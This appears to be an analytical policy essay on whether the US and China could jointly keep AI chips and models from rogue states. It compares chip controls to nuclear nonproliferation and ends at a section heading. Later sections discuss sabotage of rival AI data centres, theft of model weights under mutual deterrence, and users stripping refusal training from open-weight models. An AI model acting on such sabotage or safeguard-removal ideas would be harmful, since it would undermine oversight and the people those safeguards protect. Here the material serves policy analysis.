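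The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to stop everyone from buying Iranian oil. China had bought about 620,000 barrels a day in 2017. Its state oil companies largely withdrew, and small independent refineries known as "teapots" took over, buying at a discount. Chinese customs now record almost no Iranian crude, and much of it arrives labelled as coming from other countries. In 2025 China took about 1.4 million barrels a day, roughly 90 percent of Iran's exports, according to Gornall (2026), *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*. American sanctions had therefore pushed Iran towards a single buyer, which was buying more than twice as much as in 2017.

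### The return of sanctions in September 2025

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that Russia or China might one day use a veto to protect Iran, so they included a procedure known as snapback. Any party to the deal could complain that Iran was breaking it, and after 30 days the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If a member vetoed that resolution, the sanctions would still return.

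Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. China and Russia tried to delay it but got only four of the fifteen Security Council votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. China and Russia declared that the restoration had no legal effect. They say that the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal expired in October 2025, ending all UN measures against Iran.

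Their position has mattered in practice. The restored Resolution 1929 provides for a panel of experts on Iran, but the Council must appoint its members by consensus and never appointed any, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the empty panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it. The United States accused them of suppressing reports that would implicate their own activities, while China's envoy spoke of respecting expiry dates and avoiding political confrontation, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

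This veto is stronger evidence than the 2024 abstention because China cast it itself. Days later, on a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with Trump in writing that Iran should not have nuclear weapons. China therefore endorsed the aim after blocking the people who would have checked whether it was being met.

### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026, apart from a ceasefire from April to July. China has not fought and has pressed both sides to negotiate. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged his Iranian counterpart in Beijing on 16 September to return to the interim peace deal signed in June, according to AsiaOne's *China's top diplomat urges Iran, US to show restraint, revive talks* (2026). The UN veto came the next day.

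Chinese suppliers have reportedly helped arm Iran. Reuters reported in July that Iran had bought 300 to 400 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles from China. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that about 1,300 shipments of drone and missile parts had gone from China to Iran in the first half of the year. If Resolution 1929 is back in force, which China disputes, it bans the missile sale. In April, China's foreign ministry denied an earlier report that China was preparing to send Iran such missiles. Xi also assured Trump by letter that China was not arming Iran.

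The oil trade did collapse, but Beijing had little to do with it. The US Navy blockaded Iran's ports from April to June and again from mid-July, after the peace deal broke down. Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that Chinese buyers were getting fewer offers at higher prices by August. Gornall estimates that the September flow was about a third of the 2025 level. Brooks (2026) calculates in *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* that by late November China's crude imports were about two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, roughly equal to Iran's total exports before the collapse. Iran's crude exports were close to zero by early December, according to International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026). American forces had turned back 163 ships by then, according to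 CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, had been buying Iranian oil because it was cheap, not out of any special loyalty to Iran. AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reported in July that sales were slow during the interim deal, when Iran could export freely and was shipping more, because the teapots had found cheaper crude in Iraq, the Emirates and Qatar.

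### Four explanations for the record

The usual explanation for Chinese policy on North Korea is that China fears a collapse there, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops up to it. This fits the oil caps, which China set at a level that keeps the country running. It fits the near-total ban on North Korean exports much less well, since the ban cost the regime most of its legal foreign income. It also doesn't explain China's record on Iran, which has no border with China.

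Bargaining with Washington fits the timing of China's enforcement better. In April 2017 Trump said publicly that China would get a better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem, and he was also threatening war with North Korea. China's strictest enforcement followed within months. China relaxed enforcement in 2018, the year American tariffs began. But North Korea also stopped its tests that year, and Kim Jong Un started meeting both Xi and Trump, so Beijing had other reasons to ease off. A clearer case is from 1997, when Jiang Zemin promised Bill Clinton that China would start no new nuclear projects in Iran, and Washington then allowed American companies to sell China reactors. Beijing dropped a planned uranium conversion plant, although Iran later built one itself. The 2026 veto fits this explanation poorly, since China was about to ask Washington for concessions and blocked the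 panel anyway.

Chinese officials have often blamed smugglers for sanctions violations, and weak local enforcement explains some of the coal barges and border trade. In 2016 American officials gave Beijing evidence about a trading company in Dandong, on the North Korean border, and Chinese police opened an investigation as the United States brought charges. That suggests Beijing will sometimes act on a specific, private tip. But smuggling can't explain the tens of thousands of North Korean workers, who need permission to enter and live in China. A government that cut recorded imports by 90 percent could presumably find them.

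China's objection to American sanctions almost completely explains its purchases of Iranian oil. Beijing says it follows Security Council sanctions and is not bound by American ones, but in practice it is more cautious. On 1 May 2026 its financial regulator told banks to stop new loans to five refineries under American sanctions, and the next day its commerce ministry ordered companies to disregard those same sanctions. Banks that need dollars had to comply quietly while the government refused in public. Beijing also found a reason to reject the UN sanctions on Iran that were restored in 2025, despite its stated deference to the Security Council.

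Beijing probably enforces a ban when doing so serves a Chinese interest or when Washington imposes serious consequences for not enforcing it, and makes its legal arguments afterwards. There are too few cases to be sure, but the four explanations together fit them better than any one alone.

### Goods Beijing fears and goods it agreed to restrict

Beijing has its own reasons to keep nuclear material and enrichment equipment from North Korea. The North's test site is about 100 kilometres from the Chinese border, and the nuclear test of September 2017 shook Chinese towns. Each test also gives Japan and South Korea a reason to want more American weapons, or nuclear weapons of their own. In 2013 China's commerce ministry published a list, more than 200 pages long, of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods banned from export to North Korea. The list resembles the trigger list, but China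 wrote it under its own law.

Traders still got around the sanctions. A Chinese businessman, Sihai Cheng, supplied Iran's enrichment programme with American-made pressure gauges that he obtained through the manufacturer's subsidiary in Shanghai. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016. In 2012 North Korea paraded missiles on heavy Chinese trucks, which the manufacturer had sold for hauling timber. Beijing had a reason to prevent both sales, but it was slow to look closely at civilian trade.

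North Korean coal, seafood, textiles and labour, by contrast, do China no harm, and Beijing agreed to stop importing them only because they earn money for the weapons programme. China enforced these bans strictly while North Korea was testing weapons and Washington was pressing Beijing to act. Most of the violations that the Panel and its successor have reported involve this trade.

From Beijing's perspective, AI chips look more like coal than uranium. They are ordinary commercial goods, and Chinese officials have said nothing to suggest that they fear an Iranian or North Korean data centre. The closest match to the goods Beijing fears would be an AI model that helps terrorists make a pathogen.

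### Chips, cloud access and models so far

On paper, the United States and China have jointly denied AI chips to North Korea since December 2017. Resolution 2397 bans all exports to the country in the two customs categories that cover computers and electronics, regardless of performance, so no government needs a new treaty to refuse it servers.

Consumer electronics still get past the ban. Martyn Williams, who studies North Korean technology for the website 38 North, has documented a growing range of new smartphones in North Korea, most of them apparently made in China. A South Korean research institute reported in 2025 that North Korean scientists were doing AI research on an Nvidia gaming card. There seems to be no public evidence of data-centre AI chips in the country from either supplier.

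In an older case, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. It also admitted making 283 shipments to North Korea, which included servers and microprocessors, the kind of goods that joint denial would cover. The shipments predated the broad ban of 2017, but American rules already applied to them, and ZTE had organised itself to evade those rules.

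Iran has had more help. In March 2026 American officials accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of supplying chipmaking tools to Iran's military. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies that it said had provided satellite data for Iranian attacks. The satellite case is more like cloud computing, because the companies allegedly sold a service and no goods had to cross a border. Both cases rest on American accusations, and no UN body has examined them because the Iran panel never started work.

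North Korean programmers can get computing power without importing hardware. The same monitoring team estimated in October 2025 that 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China, where they can presumably rent the same computing power as an ordinary customer. The best evidence of AI model use concerns American models. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed hackers were the heaviest users of Gemini among the government groups it tracked. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at large American companies. Chinese developers seldom publish such reports, and anyone can download their open-weight models anonymously, so the lack of similar evidence about Chinese models is a very weak sign that North Koreans and Iranians don't use them.

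### What an agreement on chips could expect

How much evasion is tolerable depends on the aim of the restrictions. Sanctions on coal aimed to reduce North Korea's income, so cutting sales by three-quarters was a gain. If the aim is to stop a country from training a frontier model, it might also be tolerable for a quarter of the restricted compute to get through, but not if the aim is to stop a small group from running a finished model.

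Monitoring would need better protection than it had at the UN. The North Korean Panel's mandate had to be renewed about once a year, so one veto was enough to close it. A body monitoring chips could continue by default unless both powers agreed to end it. But such a rule might not be enough. The snapback procedure for Iran sanctions worked as its drafters intended, and China still treated the result as void.

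Beijing would also have to help write the list of forbidden customers. China has often evaded UN bans, but it has accepted that they bind it. It openly tells its companies to ignore American bans, and it is unlikely to enforce anything resembling Washington's current chip rules, which also target China.

Washington has not been consistent either. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned ZTE from buying American parts because it had broken the terms of its settlement. The ban nearly closed the company, but Trump lifted it within three months, after saying that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business. In October 2026 the Treasury took two Chinese animation studios off its North Korea sanctions list without explanation (Reddy 2026, *US lifts sanctions on Chinese animation studios linked to North Korean schemes*). Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States also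 treats enforcement as something to trade.

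## Whether AI chips can be guarded as fissile material is

An agreement to keep AI compute from third parties would achieve little if Washington and Beijing could not keep track of the chips. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, think the nuclear comparison fails on this point. Their AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such ingredient.

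Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material, but some already get past export controls, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better software keeps reducing the number a developer needs. Chips also have buyers in every industry. AI becomes more valuable by degrees, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other governments treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls gain time but cannot shut anyone out permanently. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

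Afina and Lewis (2023) had already made a similar case in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They point out that nuclear inspectors can detect tiny traces of bomb material, while AI is mostly software. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and is more open to the comparison. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail on AI, and why, is useful in itself.

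### Uranium and chips side by side

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | More than a dozen countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants | One Taiwanese company makes most of them; China is the main alternative |
| **Detectability** | Traces that inspectors can find long afterwards | No trace, but large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power |
| **Civilian demand** | Small for bomb-grade material | Huge, for the same chips that train the strongest models |
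| **Shelf life** | Thousands of years or more | A few years at the frontier, longer for ordinary use |
| **Quantity that matters** | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Roughly 160,000 to train a frontier model, about 16 to run a strong open one |
| **Copying** | Impossible | Impossible for chips, free for published models |

AI chips have fewer producers than uranium, which makes them easier to guard, at least for now. Nvidia has competitors, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the same Taiwanese manufacturer makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips, and it depends on one Dutch company for its most advanced machines. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary because China has a strong incentive to catch up. That is a strong objection to controls aimed at China, but a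 weaker one to joint denial, because the Chinese chipmakers would belong to the cartel.

The short shelf life of AI chips helps a ban in one way, because anyone racing at the frontier has to keep buying them. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a stockpile equal to 1 percent of one quarter's sales would equal 0.4 percent of the same quarter's sales a year later and 0.16 percent the year after that.

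Old chips remain useful, however. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation from 2022. A group that only wants to run a model can use the same chips for years, and the models that fit on them keep improving.

### How many chips leak

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The number is unknown, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

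The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, and gives about 530,000. Its largest case is an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, which alleges that they diverted $2.5 billion of hardware and says explicitly that $510 million of it reached China. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations depend on guesses. Epoch AI judges that the authorities and the press might have detected anything from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling.

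Reports published since that estimate point the same way, though some concern chips it already counts:

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, which is as far as trade statistics can go.
- In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, among them an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips.
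- American prosecutors filed four cases between November 2025 and October 2026 that together involve about $974 million of chips and servers. They charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*. Epoch AI had already counted at least one of these cases.
- Federal agents also arrested a California company owner accused of helping to send China more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. This may be one of the four.

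The clearest example of how chips lack international safeguards is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000 in its data centres. Nvidia has not found proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed also blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If a nuclear plant under safeguards could not account for more than a third of its material and turned inspectors away, the IAEA would report its government to the Security Council. Megaspeed had to answer only to Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips.

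Fissile material has been guarded far better than AI chips. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, there have been about twenty documented thefts or losses of bomb-usable material, most involving too little for a weapon.

Nearly all the evidence about chips, though, concerns smuggling into China, where buyers are rich and numerous and selling the restricted chips is legal. Joint denial would target countries such as Iran and North Korea, which have much less money to spend, and Beijing would have to treat sales to them as a crime. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips would reach Iran if both powers tried to stop them. They do show that a supplier can do little without help from the authorities in the destination country, and that a few dozen chips could go unnoticed in a flow of hundreds of thousands.

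### Chips that can report their location

Unlike uranium, an AI chip can transmit its location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the tool's coverage at 100,000 chips, well under one percent of the world's stock. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

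Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three is law yet. One, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inspections or signed statements by companies could satisfy the act as drafted, but the strictest option is a "ping", in which the chip answers a signal.

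A ping can show roughly where a chip is because no reply can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the response. Signals in optical cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, and a chip in Shenzhen could not reply fast enough to appear to be in Singapore. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

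The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, but the physics is simple and the remaining difficulties are mostly about deployment.

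The political obstacles are harder to overcome. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained tracking features or back doors, so Beijing would be unlikely to welcome American software that tracks chips around the world. An agreement might avoid this problem if each country tracked only the chips its own companies sell and told the other when some went missing. That would fit Hendrycks's idea that every power gains when the others know where their own chips are. But Huawei would have to add a tracking feature that foreign customers might dislike.

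### China as a second supplier

Chinese chips would matter less if China had none to spare. Huawei's best chips still trail Nvidia's, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need has probably limited how many Huawei can assemble. Its next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

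Outselling Nvidia in China is easier than it sounds, because Beijing has been keeping Nvidia out. Washington cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips. Beijing may therefore not give much in return for an offer of more American chips. Chinese companies still want them, given how many arrive illegally, and Beijing might value access to better chips or chipmaking machines more than the H200.

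Huawei has meanwhile started looking for customers abroad:

| Where | What Huawei is offering | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Egypt** | 2,008 Ascend chips for data centres | Bid reported in August 2026 |
| **Malaysia** | Chips for a $494 million national AI project | Government was considering them in September, despite an American warning |
| **South Korea** | First sales of its AI chips there | Reportedly planned for late 2026 |
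| **Customers outside China generally** | Rented time on Ascend 950 clusters | On sale since 30 November 2026 |

These are small amounts. When Huawei bid to build AI data centres in Egypt, the State Department assembled a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Washington had already warned about the Huawei chips that Malaysia was considering, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Huawei also hopes to profit from rising demand in South Korea, an American ally, according to *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026).

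A joint ban on selling AI chips to terrorists and rogue states would let Egypt and Malaysia keep buying, since neither is a rogue actor. But the United States and China now compete for these buyers, who can use that competition to resist conditions such as location checks. Washington and Moscow competed over Indian reactors in the same way in the 1950s. The period in which one camp could set the terms alone is ending sooner than the gap in chip quality suggests, because many customers do not need the best chips.

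### Chips for rent

Counting chips also doesn't show who is using them. A data centre can keep every chip at its declared location and still rent them out to anyone with an internet connection. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) describes one such service, and American companies sell far more computing this way. Nuclear safeguards never faced this problem because plutonium can't be used remotely.

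Washington's November rule is the first serious attempt to deal with this problem. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds together data centres that work as a unified whole, so a supplier cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. But the rule targets companies that train large models, and a customer renting sixteen chips would use only about one forty-seventh of the limit.

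Smaller customers require a different approach. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for checks similar to the "know your customer" rules for banks. Such checks would suit joint denial well, since each government could impose them at home without revealing its customers to the other. But they would also have to cover small providers in many countries, some of which attract customers by asking few questions.

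### Training a frontier model and running an open one

How much this leakage matters depends on whether a rogue actor wants to build a model or use one, because by a rough estimate the two require vastly different amounts of compute.

**Training.** Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The newest models have probably taken more. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in a real training run it might manage 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. So:

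5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 160,000 chips

These chips would cost about $5 billion at 2025 prices. The chips alone would draw 112 megawatts, and the site would be many times larger than the 10,000-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has a trillion parameters, or weights, which fill 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen chips could barely hold the model. Sixteen, in two standard servers, would leave enough memory to run it. They would cost about $500,000 to buy, or perhaps $1,000 a day to rent. A model with twice as many parameters would need about twice as many chips. Smaller models need far fewer, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, fits on a single H100.

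Training the model therefore takes about 10,000 times as many chips as running it. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about four such training runs, or for more than 40,000 separate clusters of sixteen chips, the largest size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared.

Suppose a ban stops nine in ten chips from reaching their buyers. A government that orders 160,000 would get 16,000, and a training run that would have taken ninety days would take about two and a half years. A terrorist group that orders 160 would get sixteen, which is still enough to run a published model.

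| Who | Aim | Chips needed | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile state** | Train its own frontier model | About 160,000 | Strong, if both suppliers refuse |
| **Hostile state** | Run open models for its army and hackers | Hundreds to thousands | Higher costs and some delay |
| **Terrorist group or criminal gang** | Run an open model in private | One to sixteen, owned or rented | Very little |
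| **Lone hacker** | Use a model online | None | None |
| **Thief with a closed model's weights** | Run the stolen model | Probably tens | Very little |

Huawei's bid in Egypt was for 2,008 chips. If each matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, Egypt would have about an eightieth of the chips needed for the training run, but enough for 125 of the sixteen-chip clusters.

A chip ban would work best against governments that want to build frontier AI, but Washington and Beijing are least likely to agree on those targets. They agree most readily about terrorists and criminals, whom a ban would barely affect.

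### Withholding chips while publishing models

A ban on chips alone would copy Article III of the NPT, which covers selling the means to make weapons, but leave out Article I, which covers handing over the weapons themselves. A country could keep its chips and give away the AI models trained on them without losing its own copies. Moscow and Washington never had to consider a supplier that kept its enrichment plants and gave away the enriched uranium, because doing so would have reduced the supplier's own stock.

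Copying a published model costs its developer nothing, and Chinese developers now publish most of the strongest ones, which stay within months of the best closed models. They train these models in China, on chips that China went to great trouble to get. Once the models are released, people in any sanctioned country can download them, including people in Iran, which could never have assembled the chips itself.

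American chip controls may even have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models. A company short of chips cannot serve many foreign customers from its own data centres, but it can win users and influence abroad by letting people run its model on their own machines. The more the controls limit China's compute, the more attractive this strategy becomes. Commercial habit and government approval also encourage the releases, so looser controls would probably not end them.

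The U.S. government has not filled the gap either. The November rule formally removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster. Even that category had exempted published weights.

Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users seek out the country whose AI systems have the weakest restrictions. He wants the two governments to agree on common limits for dangerous outputs. This could work for models that companies run on their own servers. But users can undo much of the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests, so developers would have to apply the limits before release. They could, for example, leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or test models and withhold the few that fail.

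The two governments could make such tests their equivalent of Article I. Beijing would give up more, since its companies depend more on open release, and India and other buyers would lose some of what they value in Chinese models. But a narrow rule on models that can help make a pathogen would leave nearly all releases alone and address the danger that both governments say they fear.

### What partial denial would buy

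Supporters of compute security can accept most of this arithmetic. Hendrycks and his co-authors never proposed chip controls as a complete answer, and they also want to guard model weights and build safeguards into models. They reply that how much computing power an actor has still determines much of what it can do.

A sixteen-chip cluster might run a few hundred copies of an open model at once. Running 100,000 copies, the number in Hendrycks's example of automated research, would take several thousand chips, and many more at the speeds he imagines. Hacking also grows with the number of copies, because each can work on a different target. A ban that kept rogue groups to a few dozen chips would limit both, provided it also covered rented chips. It would do much less to stop someone making a pathogen, because one good set of instructions might be enough.

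Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value grows gradually also supports the case for chip controls. Nuclear controls have to be nearly perfect if one bomb's worth of leaked uranium can change a country's position in the world. But if AI becomes more useful by degrees, blocking most of the chips removes much of the benefit, so a leaky ban can still be worth having. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be different, giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. In that case, the controls that matter would be those on the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to detect.

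If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, a government limited by a ban to 16,000 chips would need about two years before it could match today's 160,000-chip run in the same ninety days. A group with sixteen chips would need more than eight years. Better chips or stolen research would shorten both periods, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

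These delays apply only to actors who must train their own models. For everyone else, the delay lasts until some developer publishes an equally capable model, which so far has taken months. Governments could use two years to strengthen defences against cyberattacks or screen orders for dangerous DNA. A few months would leave time for little more than fixing the software flaws found with the newest models.

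## Whether mutual deterrence and joint denial support each other

The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues needs deterrence and denial to work at the same time. Washington and Moscow also combined the two, but they made a different kind of threat.

### Denial came before the caps

On 1 July 1968, the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two superpowers would soon begin talks on limiting their long-range missiles and missile defences. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. The two governments agreed to the first limits in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The freeze did not cover warheads, and both sides continued to fit several to each missile.

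The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to deny nuclear weapons to other countries before they agreed to cap their own. Their negotiators had settled the central wording of the NPT by December 1966, more than five years before the two countries first limited their missiles. They had accepted one earlier restraint, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but it did not cap their arsenals. The promise of arms talks probably did help the treaty, because countries without the bomb were asking for disarmament in return for signing.

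The United States and the Soviet Union already deterred each other when they cooperated on nonproliferation, but that deterrence rested on retaliation. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that rivals can police third parties while threatening each other with retaliation, but very weak evidence that they could do so under a standing threat of sabotage.

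### How each half could help the other

Keeping chips from third parties would leave fewer governments able to bid for AI dominance. With five such governments instead of two, there would be ten pairs instead of one, and each pair would need its own understanding of what provokes sabotage. Fewer contenders might also mean fewer suspects after an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney count clear attribution among seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and they think attackers could use AI to disguise their identity.

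However, a country doesn't need AI chips to sabotage a data centre. Delaney notes that an attacker could covertly hire local criminals to damage its fibre links or grid connection. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Joint denial would leave more countries unable to compete, so it could reduce the number racing to develop AI but increase the number attempting sabotage.

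The political scientist James Fearon argues that a common danger could also give the two powers a reason to talk, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike, and worries more about individuals and small groups making weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China might share an interest in containing that danger, as the superpowers did in nonproliferation, though Fearon thinks biology would be much harder to monitor and has far more legitimate users. If Fearon is right about first strikes, the two powers have less reason to sabotage each other but just as much reason to keep pathogens from terrorists, so denial would not need MAIM to support it.

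### The locks on nuclear warheads

Permissive action links are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. According to the RAND commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches. Sharing it did not require the Soviet Union to reveal where its weapons were or Washington to trust Soviet intentions. Because the locks also stop a thief or a mutinous officer from using a warhead, Washington was helping its rival deny Soviet weapons to third parties.

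RAND credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts with making this possible. The lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though conditions otherwise favoured sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

In AI, one country might help the other protect model weights or screen dangerous requests, but some of that help would strengthen a rival. A test that measures how well a model can hack, for example, could also help train it to hack. RAND therefore thinks it is safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to share technical methods.

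MAIM complicates the comparison with warhead locks because it depends on each side being able to observe and disrupt the other's projects. Delaney points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. An American laboratory that taught a Chinese one to lock up its weights would make the Chinese project harder to sabotage. Hendrycks's narrower aim of stopping only terrorists and insiders may avoid this problem. But a defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney under their article, describes stealing a rival's weights as arguably a form of attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is one of the mildest ways to enforce MAIM, but it is also a form of proliferation, because each theft creates another copy that someone has to guard.

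### Target lists, false warnings and spare data centres

Joint denial needs records of where chips are, and those records would also help an attacker. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness can make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. Satellites can already find the largest data centres. A full inventory would add the smaller and hidden ones and show which sites had the newest chips.

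Under the 1991 START treaty, Washington and Moscow gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos, in effect exchanging target lists. They could accept this risk partly because their submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. MAIM has no equivalent of the submarines, because it works only if the AI projects stay vulnerable.

The conflict is smaller if each government tracks only its own companies' exports. The NPT made a similar distinction by not requiring the nuclear powers to open their weapons plants to inspectors. But American companies also rely on data centres abroad, and records of exports to the Gulf would cover some places where they might train their models.

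Sabotage would also make warnings harder to believe. When Brezhnev wrote to Carter about South Africa's test site in 1977, American satellites could check the claim within days. Satellites can't show whether a few hundred chips have left a data centre or who is renting them. If Chinese agents had recently corrupted an American training run, officials in Washington might suspect that a Chinese tip about a Gulf data centre was a trick to get it closed. Mueller expects traceable attacks to do much to convince the victim that the attacker is preparing for war.

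The threat of sabotage also gives each power a reason to build up its partners. Mueller lists spare capacity, including in allied countries, as one way to protect an AI industry from attack. Data centres in a friendly country would let a government carry on if it lost some at home. China has the stronger incentive because losing far less compute would stall its AI projects, although it will need more chips before it can spare many. It also has a reason to share its models, since Chinese experts, according to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, see open-source models as a long-term way to win influence over the world's AI networks. A government that expects attacks on its data centres would be reluctant to help its rival keep chips from the countries that might host replacements.

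### The critics of MAIM and the replies

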